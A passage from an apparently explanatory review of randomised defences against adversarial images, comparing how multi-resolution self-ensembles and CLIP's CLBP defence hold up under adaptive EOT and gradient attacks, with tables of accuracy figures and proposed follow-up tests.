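| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Optimised with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and steps, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when the researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average to compute the perturbation, then tested the altered pictures on the original defence. CrossMax had made the gradients hard to follow, but it gave much less protection against perturbations computed without it. The attack also improved with more random draws, up to about 100 per step. Combining it with a second attack brought accuracy down to 10.9% and 13.6%.

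The first version of this re-evaluation contained a serious error. Each stage of the attack measured its perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that some perturbations had reached 160/255, 20 times the limit. Fort also argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that respect the limit, and that the resulting changes often make sense to people. The figures above come from the corrected version, so the oversized perturbations don't affect them. An accuracy of 11% is still better than an undefended network would normally achieve, but it is less than a fifth of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind some of the original results, because those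 weren't public.

### Thirty-two copies and a vote weighted by agreement

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a newer defence for CLIP in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, and they did test it against an attack that averages over random copies. Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP) leaves CLIP itself unchanged and trains two small add-on networks. One uses the class captions to adjust how CLIP processes the picture, and the other uses the picture to adjust the captions.

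CLBP runs this process on 32 random copies and gives more weight to copies that agree with others. If $z_i$ holds the features of copy $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of $K$ copies most similar to it, the copy's agreement score $s_i$ and weight $\alpha_i$ are

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in N_i}\cos(z_i,z_j),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_r e^{s_r/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly agreement counts. The final scores are the weighted average over the copies.

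The paper proves that this rule limits the influence of outliers. Suppose 24 of 32 copies agree closely, and the other eight have agreement scores lower by $2\tau$. The eight outliers get only about 4% of the weight, instead of 25%. But the theorem doesn't establish which group is right. If the attack fools 24 copies in the same way, the eight correct ones are the outliers, and the rule gives them almost no weight.

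Liu and colleagues tested different numbers of copies on DTD, a collection of texture photographs, at an attack budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 10.26% with one copy, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four. With eight, 16 or 32 copies, it stayed between 46.6% and 47.7%. The weighting normally compares each copy with four others or fewer, so it may not work properly with only one or two copies, which could exaggerate the early gains. The plateau suggests that further copies of the same photograph add little new information.

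According to the paper, its attacks target the full defence, but the separate EOT test did far more damage than the main test. The table compares the two at a budget of 1/255. "Adapted" means that the add-on networks were trained on 16 pictures per class from the relevant dataset. Caltech101 is a collection of object photographs.

| Dataset and version | Main test | EOT test, one draw | EOT test, four draws |
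|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, not adapted | 39.0% | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| DTD, adapted | 57.6% | 22.9% | 19.3% |
| Caltech101, not adapted | 86.9% | 79.6% | 73.1% |
| Caltech101, adapted | 92.0% | 68.6% | 60.4% |

With one draw per step, the EOT test should closely resemble an ordinary attack on the full defence. The adapted model's drop from 57.6% to 22.9% on DTD therefore suggests that the main attack handled the random copies differently, perhaps by keeping them fixed. The adapted models beat the others in the main test but do worse than them in the EOT test, so much of the apparent benefit of adaptation may be due to the main attack being weak.

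The result also casts doubt on the experiment with different numbers of copies. The attack used there left 47% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, whereas EOT left 19.3% on the same dataset with a quarter of that budget.

Liu and colleagues conclude that misleading gradients don't explain CLBP's gains, because CLBP still beats R-TPT, an earlier defence that also averages over copies, under the same EOT attack. That shows CLBP is better against this attack, but a stronger one might defeat both. Accuracy was still falling as EOT went from one draw to four, and attacking the multi-resolution defence had required about 100. Using eight random restarts instead of one in the ordinary attack also lowered accuracy on DTD from 57.6% to 37.8%, but the paper doesn't combine restarts with EOT.

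### How much protection is left, and what to test next

The defences tested with the most thorough attacks mostly lost the largest share of their reported accuracy. Random resizing lost all of it, and random transformations on Imagenette kept 9% of the accuracy that remained under ordinary EOT. The multi-resolution defence kept 18% of its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28% on CIFAR-100. The main exception is random transformations on CIFAR-10, where the improved attack lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%. CLBP kept between 33% and 84% of its accuracy in the main test, but it has been tested with a weaker attack than the others.

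For SCC, this share is unknown. A first adaptive test could average gradients over SCC's random flips and noise, and compute those gradients as if the correction step were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did with other clean-up steps. The correction changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, so ignoring it might work well. For CLBP, the obvious next test would use 100 draws per step, several restarts and a plain average in place of the agreement weights.

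The experiments on SCC and CLBP all edit image files, and the CLBP paper leaves patches and physical attacks to future work. Altered copies may do little against an object like the printed turtle, because its pattern still fools classifiers after much larger changes than a flip or a small crop.

None of these studies directly compares altered copies with real viewpoints. A fair test would use one classifier and one pooling rule to compare 12 altered copies of a single photograph with 12 photographs taken around the same mug. In both cases, the attacker would know the defence and have the same limit on how much each pixel could change. If the attacker could edit only one photograph, the real viewpoints should protect much better, since 11 of the 12 would be untouched. If the attacker could edit all 12 separately, the copies might protect better, because a single perturbation would have to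 work on all of them. If the attacker painted the mug instead, the result would depend on whether the paint's effect varies more between camera positions or between crops.
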